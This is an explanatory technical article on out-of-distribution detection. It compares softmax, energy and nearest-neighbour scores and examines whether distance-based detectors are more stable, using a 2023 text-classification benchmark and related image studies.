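# Are nearest-neighbour distances more stable than logit-based scores for out-of-distribution detection?

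## How softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour detectors score an input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier that sorts news headlines into seven topics will assign one of those topics to any input, even a restaurant review or a sentence in Portuguese, because it has no way to answer "none of these". An OOD detector decides whether each input comes from the training distribution (in-distribution, or ID) or a different one. If the input is OOD, the system can withhold the prediction or send the input to a person. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) have in mind a document-processing platform where a human expert takes over whatever the detector flags.

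*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) compares OOD detection with closely related tasks. In open-set recognition, a model is trained on some classes of a dataset and tested on all of them. Novelty detection is the extreme case with one known class, and anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples in the training data. OOD detection borrows methods from all of these, but the system must also classify ID inputs.

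Many detectors work without retraining the classifier. They compute one score per input and compare it with a threshold. One family computes the score from the classifier's outputs, and another measures how far the input's representation inside the network is from those of the training data. Baran and colleagues compared detectors from both families on text and suggested that distance-based ones are "more stable in terms of different data characteristics". Judging that claim requires knowing what each score measures and what "stable" means, and the meaning of "stable" is harder to establish.

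### From input to logits

A neural classifier works in stages. Its layers turn an input x into a vector φ(x), the feature or embedding. In the image networks that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, this vector has 512 entries for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 2,048 for ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The last layer holds one weight vector wᵢ and one constant bᵢ per class, and computes a raw score, the logit, for each:

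fᵢ = wᵢ · φ(x) + bᵢ

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Using ten weight vectors to convert 512 features into ten logits loses any variation in the features that doesn't change the logits. Softmax also loses the overall level of the logits, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The detectors therefore work from different information. Nearest-neighbour detectors use the features, the energy score uses the logits, and the softmax score uses the probabilities.

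Whatever the stage, the detector computes a score S(x), accepts the input as ID if S(x) ≥ λ, and flags it as OOD otherwise, where λ is the threshold. A higher score means the input is more ID-like. Some works use the opposite convention, which only reverses the inequality.

### The softmax and energy scores

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's probability for its top class:

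MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using a classifier's top softmax probability as the score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, after observing that it tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or OOD ones. They did not trust it as a probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. Yet a real digit still scored higher than a noise image in about 90% of pairs. Detection depends only on how the scores rank inputs, and the ranking can be right even when the probabilities are badly inflated.

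Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back one stage, to the logits. They took the free energy from physics-inspired models and wrote it for an ordinary classifier as

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / T)

where T is a temperature, which one can simply set to 1. ID inputs should have low energy and OOD inputs high energy. Since that is the reverse of the usual convention, Liu and colleagues use −E(x) for detection, and the energy score is therefore

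energy score(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

with higher values more ID-like. The minus sign is easy to trip over. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), print the same formula for E but state that OOD inputs usually get the lower free energy, which is the wrong way round.

The energy score is close to a familiar quantity. The log of summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum: it always exceeds the largest logit, by no more than the log of the number of classes. So the energy score mostly tracks how large the top logit is. MSP tracks how far the top logit stands above the others. Liu and colleagues make the connection exact:

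log MSP(x) = (largest logit) − (energy score)

Two inputs can have nearly the same maximum softmax probability (MSP) but very different energy scores. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 image has an MSP of 1.0 and an OOD photograph of a house number has an MSP of 0.99, while their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. In both cases the top logit is far above the others, but it is lower for the house number.

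### The nearest-neighbour distance

Researchers had used nearest neighbours for anomaly detection before, mostly with a single normal class or with tabular data. Sun and colleagues brought the idea to OOD detection with deep classifiers. Their k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector never touches the logits:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and collect their features.
2. Divide each feature by its own length, so that every vector has length 1 and only its direction remains. (Raw lengths mislead, since ID features tend to be longer than OOD ones.)
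3. Store these vectors.
4. For a new input, compute the feature and scale it to length 1 in the same way.
5. Measure the Euclidean distance from this vector to each stored one, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest, rₖ.
6. Flag the input as OOD if rₖ exceeds a threshold. Choose that threshold on ID data alone, typically so that the detector accepts 95% of them.

Sun and colleagues use −rₖ as the score, to match the convention that higher scores are more ID-like. The distance between two vectors of length 1 depends only on the angle between them, and ranges from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).

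With k = 1, a single unusual training example could make a nearby OOD input look familiar, whereas with a larger k the distance is small only where training features are dense. Sun and colleagues chose k with a validation procedure, which gave 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. The search doesn't use class labels, so the k neighbours may belong to any mixture of classes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) used the older Mahalanobis distance, which does depend on class labels because it measures how far a feature lies from the closest class mean, scaled by the features' covariance.

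### One point, three scores

Suppose a classifier has two classes and two-dimensional features. Its weight vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with no bias terms. The training features lie near (3, 0) for one class and near (−3, 0) for the other. A new input has the feature vector (3, 0).

The logits are 3 and −3. Their exponentials are 20.086 and 0.050, which sum to 20.135. MSP is 20.086 / 20.135, or 0.998, and the energy score is the log of 20.135, or 3.00.

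For the KNN distance, suppose the store holds three training features from the right-hand class, (3.1, 0.1), (2.9, −0.1) and (3.0, 0.2), and three similar ones from the left-hand class. After all features are scaled to length 1, the test feature is (1, 0), and the right-hand features lie about 0.032, 0.034 and 0.067 from it. With k = 2, the KNN distance is 0.034. With k = 4, the fourth neighbour comes from the left-hand class, so the distance is just under 2. A k that is too large for the data can therefore make an ordinary input look far from the training data. This effect is weaker in real feature spaces because related classes lie near each other. The k of 1,000 used on ImageNet is roughly the number of training images per class.

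All three scores correctly mark the point as ID. Both weight vectors have a zero as their second entry, so a feature's second coordinate doesn't affect the logits. MSP and energy therefore can't depend on that coordinate, but the KNN distance can.

### Comparing detectors: AUROC and FPR95

A probability of 0.998, an energy score of 3.00 and a distance of 0.034 are on different scales, so detectors have to be compared by how well they separate ID from OOD inputs.

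The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen ID input has a more ID-like score than a randomly chosen OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.5. The ID input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 83%. A score unrelated to whether an input is ID or OOD has an AUROC of 50%.

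A working system needs a threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at one particular setting. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that it then wrongly accepts, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues use this definition, as do Sun and colleagues. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large image benchmark, treats OOD rather than ID as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, but FPR95 is not, so the definition needs checking before FPR95 figures from different papers are compared.

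Which detector is better can also depend on which of the two measures is used. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, which used a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of textures, the energy score had a better FPR95 than MSP (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so a score can have a lower AUROC because it does worse at thresholds nobody would use.

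### Kinds of shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two ways a text can differ from the training data. They split the representation of an input into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which have the same distribution for every class. A *semantic shift* changes the semantic features, usually because the input belongs to a class that was absent from training. In their example, a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers. A *background shift* changes the background features. For example, film and book reviews use much the same words of praise ("best", "beautifully"), but film reviews often contain "movie" where book reviews contain "book".

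In the two-class example, the first coordinate is semantic and the second is background. Arora and colleagues use nearly the same construction in a simulation with 200 dimensions, where the best linear classifier has zero weight on every background feature.

Image researchers usually call changes of style, lighting or image quality *covariate shift* and treat them as a separate case. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, since "dog" is still the right answer and the classifier should predict it. Baran and colleagues, working on text, train a sentiment classifier on film reviews and count restaurant reviews as OOD, although "positive" and "negative" still apply. A detector that reacts strongly to a change of style therefore scores better on the text benchmark, while under Zhang and colleagues' convention the same reaction to a blurry dog is a false alarm. Both conventions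 are defensible. A bank, for example, may well want to know that its documents have started to come from a new source, even if the classifier still labels them correctly. But a claim that one detector is better at OOD detection, or more stable, means different things under the two conventions.

OOD data are called near or far depending on how closely they resemble the training data, and near-OOD data are harder to tell from ID data. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining image detectors, says that near-OOD data have only a semantic shift, while far-OOD data also have a large covariate shift, which makes them easier to spot. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put the objects of CIFAR-100 in the near group and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery in the far group. They found no clear semantic division for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they sorted the OOD datasets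 by how well existing detectors did on them. This is practical, but it means that the near-OOD label on ImageNet partly reflects what detectors at the time found difficult.

For text, Baran and colleagues start from a classifier of news headlines. They count headlines from other news categories as near-OOD, along with tweets on similar topics, even though tweets also differ in style. Reviews of films, hotels and restaurants are far-OOD, and texts in languages other than English are distinct-OOD.

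### Five meanings of "stable"

A detector is stable if its performance changes little with conditions, but there are several ways to measure that change, and they do not agree. Here are the AUROCs (in %) of three invented detectors on four invented OOD datasets.

| Detector | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Spread | Worst case | Rank on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
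| A | 70 | 71 | 72 | 71 | 2 | 70 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| B | 76 | 85 | 95 | 97 | 21 | 76 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| C | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 6 | 84 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |

Detector A is the most stable of the three by *spread across datasets*, the gap between a detector's best and worst results. It is also the worst detector on every dataset, since spread does not measure how well a detector performs. High scores can also produce a small spread. AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so a detector that scores in the high nineties on every dataset will have a small spread almost automatically.

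C has the best worst-case result, never falling below 84%. The worst case probably matters more than spread to someone who does not know what kind of OOD input will turn up. B has the highest average of the three (88.25%, against 87% for C) but drops to 76% on dataset 1.

If stability means *constant rank among methods*, A again counts as the most stable, because it always comes last. Constant rank is therefore only useful when the rank is also high. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) accordingly defines robustness as consistently strong detection across training strategies, and orders 21 detectors by their mean rank over 56 models. Many of the top-ranked methods varied a good deal, with excellent results under one training recipe and mediocre results under another. A detector's rank can also change when a rival is added or removed, even though the detector itself stays the same. Ranks can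 also reflect chance. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) examined the practice of averaging five simulated experiments, and ran 1,000 simulations per dataset to see how often each method would come first. Which of three leading methods won depended largely on chance. On one dataset and metric, even the plain softmax baseline had a better than 15% chance of winning.

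*Little variation between training seeds* concerns the underlying classifier. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs of the same recipe give two different networks. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five ImageNet networks that differed only in their seed. Classification accuracy ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%, but MSP's FPR95 on photographs of plants and animals ranged from 55.68% to 60.97%. For RankFeat, a detector that removes the dominant component of the feature matrix, they report FPR95 values from 46.58% to 84.70% across five seeds of one architecture. RankFeat beat the energy score on one network and lost to it on two others. Accuracy on ID data does not reveal this variation, and a benchmark that tests a single network cannot separate the detector's merits from the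 effect of the seed.

The last meaning is *a threshold that still works on new data*, which AUROC doesn't measure. Suppose a KNN detector gives three ID inputs distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and two OOD inputs distances of 0.6 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.35, it classifies all five correctly. Then a change of camera adds 0.3 to every distance. The AUROC is still 100% because the order hasn't changed, but all three ID inputs are now beyond the threshold, so the detector flags all five inputs as OOD.

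A milder version of this effect occurs with real data, even without a new camera. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data to flag 10% of ID inputs, then measured the rate on ID test data in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. The detectors flagged 19.4%, and the rate ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 times the intended one across families of networks. The test features had a different variance from the training features, and correcting the shift in their mean did not help. Thresholds set on held-out ID test data gave 10.0%, so even when a threshold is chosen on ID data alone, the choice of ID data matters a good deal in practice.

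## The 2023 text benchmark behind the stability claim

Most OOD detectors were first developed for images. Baran and colleagues applied eight of them to text classifiers and presented the results in July 2023 at a student workshop of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They did not test text generation. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that detectors from vision do not transfer as easily to that task.

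This early result comes entirely from one small model, RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model with about 110 million parameters. Baran and colleagues added a classification layer and fine-tuned the model separately on seven ID datasets, using five random seeds for each. Each run lasted at most 100 passes over the data and stopped early if ten passes brought no improvement. Training the resulting 35 models took 222 hours on a mid-range graphics card.

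All eight detectors are post-hoc, meaning they don't retrain the classifier. MSP is the baseline, and the energy score and KNN matter most here. ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses both the features and the logits. The other four are ReAct, which caps unusually high activations; KL-Matching, which compares the predicted probabilities with the typical ones for each class; GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient in the last layer; and DICE, which keeps only some of the weights.

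Baran and colleagues did not tune any of these. They used the settings recommended in the original papers, and they list this as a limitation of the study. For KNN, the recommended setting is unclear because Sun and colleagues chose a different k for each image dataset. Baran and colleagues do not report the k they used. The choice could matter because the training sets range from 1,959 documents to 66,223 headlines. A k of 1,000 would be about 1.5% of the headlines but about half of the smallest set.

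### One headline classifier, eight kinds of OOD text

The first scenario uses a single ID dataset, headlines from the news site HuffPost. Baran and colleagues merged its 42 categories into 17, trained the classifier on the seven largest and held out the other ten as OOD data. The remaining OOD data are tweets, foreign-language texts and three sets of reviews: SST-2 (short extracts from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of businesses such as restaurants). The ID headlines average 10 words. AUROCs are percentages averaged over the five seeds.

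| OOD data | Average words | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other news categories | 10 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| Tweets | 30 | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 89.2 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 84.2 | 92.6 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Yelp | 133 | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
| IMDB | 231 | 96.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.6 |
| Other languages | 19 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.1 |
| Shuffled ID headlines | 10 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 60.7 |
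| Shuffled headlines, other categories | 10 | 80.5 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 86.1 |

KNN has the highest AUROC in every row, and none of the four detectors missing from the table beats it either. How much it wins by varies a lot. On tweets it leads the energy score by 8.1 points, but on IMDB by only 0.2, because both are almost perfect there. On the other news categories, which are probably the closest thing here to a new topic turning up in a working system, the lead is 2.5 points. KNN's FPR95 on those headlines is 73.9%, against 75.2% for energy, so neither detector would be much use at that threshold. (Baran and colleagues do not specify whether ID or OOD inputs count as positives in their FPR95.)

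Across the first six rows, ViM has the smallest standard deviation, 5.9 points, compared with 7.0 for KNN and 8.2 for energy. This is partly because it scores poorly on the easy cases, falling below even MSP on IMDB and Yelp.

To make the shuffled headlines, Baran and colleagues pooled all the words within each news category and drew new "headlines" from the pool, keeping the original number of words in each. A shuffled sports headline is therefore a string of words from sports headlines in no sensible order. A person would reject it at once, but KNN, the best method on this test, scored only 67.6%, with an FPR95 of 85.7%. When the words came from the held-out categories instead, KNN scored 88.7%, compared with 80.1% on the real headlines from those categories.

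Baran and colleagues conclude that the classifier still behaves much like a bag-of-words model, which represents a text by the words it contains, regardless of order. That seems a fair reading, because fine-tuning rewards features that separate topics, and topic words do this well in any order. If the features barely encode word order, measuring distances between them won't recover it.

### Twelve pairs of datasets

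The second scenario separates semantic shift from background shift. For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues used three top-level subjects (computers, politics and sport) from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion group posts. Each subject contains four or five groups. They trained a classifier to tell apart the groups within one subject, then tested it on posts from the other two subjects. For background shift, they trained a two-class sentiment classifier on one of IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp, then tested it on the other two datasets.

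| Training data → OOD data | Average words | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic shift* | | | | | |
| Computers → politics | 219 → 407 | 91.5 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| Computers → sport | 219 → 224 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 97.7 |
| Politics → computers | 407 → 219 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Politics → sport | 407 → 224 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Sport → computers | 224 → 219 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
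| Sport → politics | 224 → 407 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| *Background shift* | | | | | |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 231 → 10 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 231 → 133 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 10 → 231 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 87.2 | 83.9 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 10 → 133 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 87.8 | 80.1 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 133 → 231 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 84.7 | 88.6 |
| Yelp → SST-2 | 133 → 10 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 |

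ViM is the best detector on all six semantic-shift pairs, and KNN is second on each. On the six background-shift pairs, ViM and KNN are each best on three. KNN beats the energy score on all twelve pairs, but its lead is at most two points on the semantic-shift pairs, compared with more than 22 on IMDB → Yelp, a background-shift pair.

The energy score is better than MSP on every semantic pair and slightly worse on every background pair. The number of classes may explain much of this. If a classifier has two classes with logits a and −a, MSP and the energy score both rise with the absolute value of a, so they rank all inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. A trained sentiment classifier won't have exactly mirrored logits, but the two scores never differ by more than 1.1 points on the background pairs. With four or five classes, the two scores can rank inputs differently. The two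 halves of the table therefore differ in the number of classes and the amount of training data (about 2,000 to 3,000 documents for the newsgroup classifiers, 25,000 to 50,000 for the sentiment ones), as well as the type of shift.

The absolute numbers also seem to depend on training and evaluation details. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports MSP for RoBERTa-base on the same six sentiment pairs, and every AUROC is lower than the one Baran and colleagues report. On SST-2 → IMDB, it is 66.2% compared with their 83.2%.

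### Is KNN more stable in this table?

Baran and colleagues compare KNN with ViM just before suggesting that KNN is more stable. They observe that ViM is not always the best under background shift, and that SST-2, whose texts are much shorter than those of IMDB and Yelp, causes trouble only as the training set. They were not directly comparing KNN with softmax or energy at that point, and they call both KNN and ViM stable in their conclusions. Reading the sentence as a claim that distances are more stable than logit-based scores goes beyond what they wrote, although the same table can be used to check that claim.

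The following summary uses the twelve AUROCs in each column. It reports population standard deviations across dataset pairs, with a divisor of 12, or 6 for background shift alone.

| | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all 12 pairs | 87.5 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Standard deviation, all 12 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Lowest AUROC | 75.7 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 80.1 |
| Mean, semantic shift | 93.0 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 98.1 |
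| Mean, background shift | 81.9 | 81.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Standard deviation, background shift | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

Over all 12 pairs, KNN has the smallest spread and the best worst case, with a lowest AUROC almost ten points above energy's. But most of energy's extra spread comes from its larger drop between semantic and background shift. Its mean falls by 14.4 points, while KNN's falls by 4.4. Within background shift, where the choice of detector matters most, the two have the same standard deviation, though the gap between best and worst is a little smaller for KNN (13.8 points against 16.6). KNN's six background-shift results fall into two clusters, three around 98% and three between 84% and 88%, so its performance depends on the datasets despite its good average.

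The table therefore supports the claim that KNN is more stable across these two types of shift and has a higher worst case. It doesn't show that KNN has a clearly smaller spread within a single type of shift. KNN does vary less than ViM, the comparison Baran and colleagues had in mind, under background shift (5.8 points against 7.5). All these standard deviations are imprecise, because there are only six pairs, made from three datasets.

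The drop from semantic to background shift also depends on the choice of semantic pairs. Posts about computers and posts about politics share little vocabulary, so they are easy to separate. The held-out news categories are also a semantic shift, but on them KNN scores 80.1% and energy 77.6%, both below their background-shift means. If all the semantic pairs had been this similar, both detectors might have scored higher under background shift than under semantic shift.

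KNN's rank is very steady. Across both scenarios, the benchmark compares the eight detectors 20 times, and KNN has the highest AUROC in 11 comparisons and the second highest in the other nine. ViM ranks first in those nine, but it drops to seventh on IMDB reviews in the headline scenario.

KNN's AUROC also varies less between training seeds than energy's. Its standard deviation over the five seeds is smaller on all 12 pairs and averages 0.7 points, against 1.6 for energy. Under background shift, however, KNN's FPR95 varies more than energy's on four of the six pairs.

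On the background pairs, KNN's FPR95 ranges from 3.8% (Yelp → SST-2) to 88.3% (SST-2 → IMDB), while energy's ranges only from 58.6% to 92.8%. Energy is the more even of the two by this measure because it does badly on every pair. KNN's mean is much lower, at 45.9% against 78.1%. On SST-2 → IMDB, however, KNN does worse than energy (79.6%) and MSP (77.7%) despite its higher AUROC, and its FPR95 there varies by 10.9 points between seeds. The benchmark did not measure the remaining sense of stability, which is whether a threshold chosen on one dataset still works on another.

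### Can text length explain the pattern?

Baran and colleagues suspect that text length explains some of these differences, and warn that ViM is probably sensitive to being trained on short texts and tested on long ones. Their results fit that warning quite well. ViM trails KNN by between 3.3 and 9.2 points on all four combinations of short training texts (headlines or SST-2) and long OOD texts (IMDB or Yelp). When the headline classifier is tested on the equally short SST-2 texts, ViM trails by only 0.4 points.

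Whatever causes this also affects KNN. It scores 97.8% when trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, but 87.2% when the two are swapped. With Yelp in place of IMDB, it scores 98.5% and 87.8%. The length gap within each pair is the same in both directions, so the task looks harder for KNN when it is trained on the shorter texts and tested on the longer ones.

Two other results are hard to explain by length alone. KNN's lowest AUROC in the second scenario, 84.7%, is for Yelp → IMDB, where both datasets consist of long texts. The headline classifier, trained on texts as short as SST-2's, detects IMDB reviews with an AUROC of 99.8%, nearly 13 points higher than the SST-2 classifier achieves on reviews from the same dataset. The change in length is almost identical in the two cases, but the headline classifier was trained to sort news by topic, while the SST-2 classifier was trained to judge film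 reviews, which are also what IMDB contains.

Subject matter doesn't fully explain the results either. For a classifier trained on SST-2, KNN detects Yelp's business reviews hardly better than IMDB's film reviews (87.8% against 87.2%), even though SST-2 is also about films. For a classifier trained on IMDB, KNN detects SST-2 and Yelp about equally well (97.8% and 97.5%), although SST-2 differs greatly in length but not in subject, while Yelp differs in subject and much less in length.

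SST-2 also differs from the other review datasets in form. Baran and colleagues describe it as almost 70,000 sentences, but according to the description of the original treebank on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, only 6,920 of the 76,961 labels for the two-class task belong to whole sentences. The rest belong to phrases within those sentences, so most of the "short reviews" must be fragments. A classifier trained on them is therefore trained on few complete sentences and no complete reviews, and an IMDB review differs from its training data in length, source and kind of text at once.

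The benchmark has one dataset for each combination of length, subject and source, so its results don't show which of these factors caused the 10-point drop. A cleaner test would cut the same texts to different lengths, as Liu and Shu (2026) did with Reddit comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*.

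## The case for nearest-neighbour distances

KNN's good results on text fit an argument that predates the KNN detector. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart, so the logits keep what separates those classes and lose much of the rest, which may include what makes an input unusual. The features, which are computed one stage earlier, keep more of that information. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* made this point in 2018 and called the softmax output "label-overfitted", because a classifier can be very confident about an abnormal input that lies far from the boundary between classes. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the hybrid detector in the text benchmark, makes the same argument under the heading "The Missing Info in Logits".

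A related complaint is that softmax measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 gets a low top probability, even though such digits are normal in a collection of handwriting. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) therefore uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities to measure ambiguity between known classes, and the density of training features to measure unfamiliarity. It also shows that training only loosely determines the softmax output on OOD data. Thirty networks with the same architecture, all trained on CIFAR-10, gave considerably different distributions of entropy on photographs of house numbers.

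### Inputs that the logits cannot tell apart

In the earlier two-class example, the training features lay near (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the logits did not depend on the second coordinate. A new input with features (3, 10) therefore has the same logits as one with features (3, 0), so no score computed from the logits, including MSP and energy, can distinguish them.

KNN can distinguish (3, 10) from (3, 0). Scaled to length 1, (3, 10) becomes (0.287, 0.958) and (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), which are 1.19 apart. With k = 2 and the same six stored features as before, the KNN distance is 1.17 for (3, 10) and 0.034 for (3, 0).

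The example is built to favour KNN, since everything unusual about the input lies in the one direction that the logits ignore. Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens with real images. They split each feature vector from an ImageNet classifier into a part that affects the logits and a perpendicular part that doesn't, then scored images only by the angle between the whole vector and the first part. This crude score separated ImageNet from photographs of textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than the logit and softmax scores they compared. So the part that the logits ignore can hold a lot of information, even with 1,000 classes. Scores of this kind did worse on photographs of plants and animals. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the scores ignore which class an image resembles, which matters when the OOD species look much like the ones in the training set. KNN compares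 whole feature vectors, so it uses both parts.

If each stage of the network loses information, using earlier layers should help, and in one test it did. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* compared several scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with images of house numbers as the OOD data. MSP had an FPR95 of 67.5%. The Mahalanobis distance in the final features reduced this to 45.5%, and a weighted sum of Mahalanobis scores from several layers reduced it to 8.6%. The last figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers fitted the weights on validation samples.

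### Why few classes make the loss worse

A classifier with C classes has C weight vectors, so its logits depend on at most C directions in feature space. An ImageNet classifier's logits might therefore depend on 1,000 of its 2,048 directions. MSP depends on at most C − 1, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. RoBERTa-base has 768 features, and in a two-class sentiment classifier MSP depends on just one direction, so a text can differ from the training data in the other 767 without changing its MSP score.

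*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows that, on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, a standard softmax classifier assigns one class a probability close to 1 everywhere, including regions with no data, except on the boundary between the two classes.

The text benchmark fits this account. With Yelp reviews as OOD data, KNN beat energy by more than 22 points of AUROC on the two-class IMDB classifier, but by less than one point on the seven-class headline classifier. But Baran and colleagues' two classifiers differ in subject matter as well as number of classes, and reviews are easy to tell from headlines anyway. A cleaner test would merge the seven headline classes into two and retrain. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021), an earlier study of text models whose training sets include SST-2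 and IMDB, also supports the account. In its experiments, the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP by a wide margin on average.

However, having few classes can also damage the features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The task didn't require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, so the difference was missing from the features as well as the logits. RoBERTa is probably less exposed to this problem, because pretraining on general text gives it many features that a sentiment task would not have produced.

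The logits are a function of the features, so they can't contain any information the features lack. This doesn't guarantee that nearest-neighbour distances will work, because the features may also lack the information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Even if the features contain it, a plain Euclidean distance may not use it well.

### Confidence far from the training data

Supporters of distances also point to a theorem about what softmax does far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Take almost any input x and multiply it by an ever larger factor α. The softmax probability of some class then approaches 1. The proof is short:

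1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex and finite in number, so as α grows, αx eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. In that region, each logit has the form α·sᵢ + aᵢ. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope sᵢ, the top logit pulls away from the others in proportion to α.
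4. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so the top probability goes to 1.

The theorem makes the mild assumption that no region gives two classes identical linear weights, which would allow a permanent tie. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Images don't meet this second assumption because pixel values have a fixed range, as Hein and colleagues point out. They scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the results were no longer valid images, but when they forced the pixel values back into range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

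For ordinary OOD images, however, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence mostly ranks them correctly below its own test images, with AUROCs of 85% to 87%. Its average confidence was 94.9% on the test images. On four other image datasets it was between 73.8% and 80.0%, which is lower but still too high.

The theorem has little bearing on the text benchmark because its proof doesn't carry over to RoBERTa, which isn't piecewise linear and repeatedly rescales its internal vectors. The theorem also doesn't cover energy, which follows the top logit. If every logit's slope in the final region is negative, energy falls as α grows, while MSP still goes to 1.

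KNN may not avoid the problem either. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function network, which computes its outputs from distances to the training points, assigns nearly equal probability to every class far from the data. That favours distances in principle. But KNN as Sun and colleagues define it scales every feature vector to length 1. In the final region of a ReLU network the features are also linear in α, so their direction converges as α grows, and so does the KNN distance. The theorem does not rule out that the limiting direction lies close to a training feature.

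Evidence from real distribution shifts suggests that classifiers tend to become less confident, rather than more, as inputs become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested classifiers on eight datasets, including one of Amazon reviews. Confidence tended to fall because predictions moved towards the overall class frequencies. The pattern failed for some inputs, including adversarial ones.

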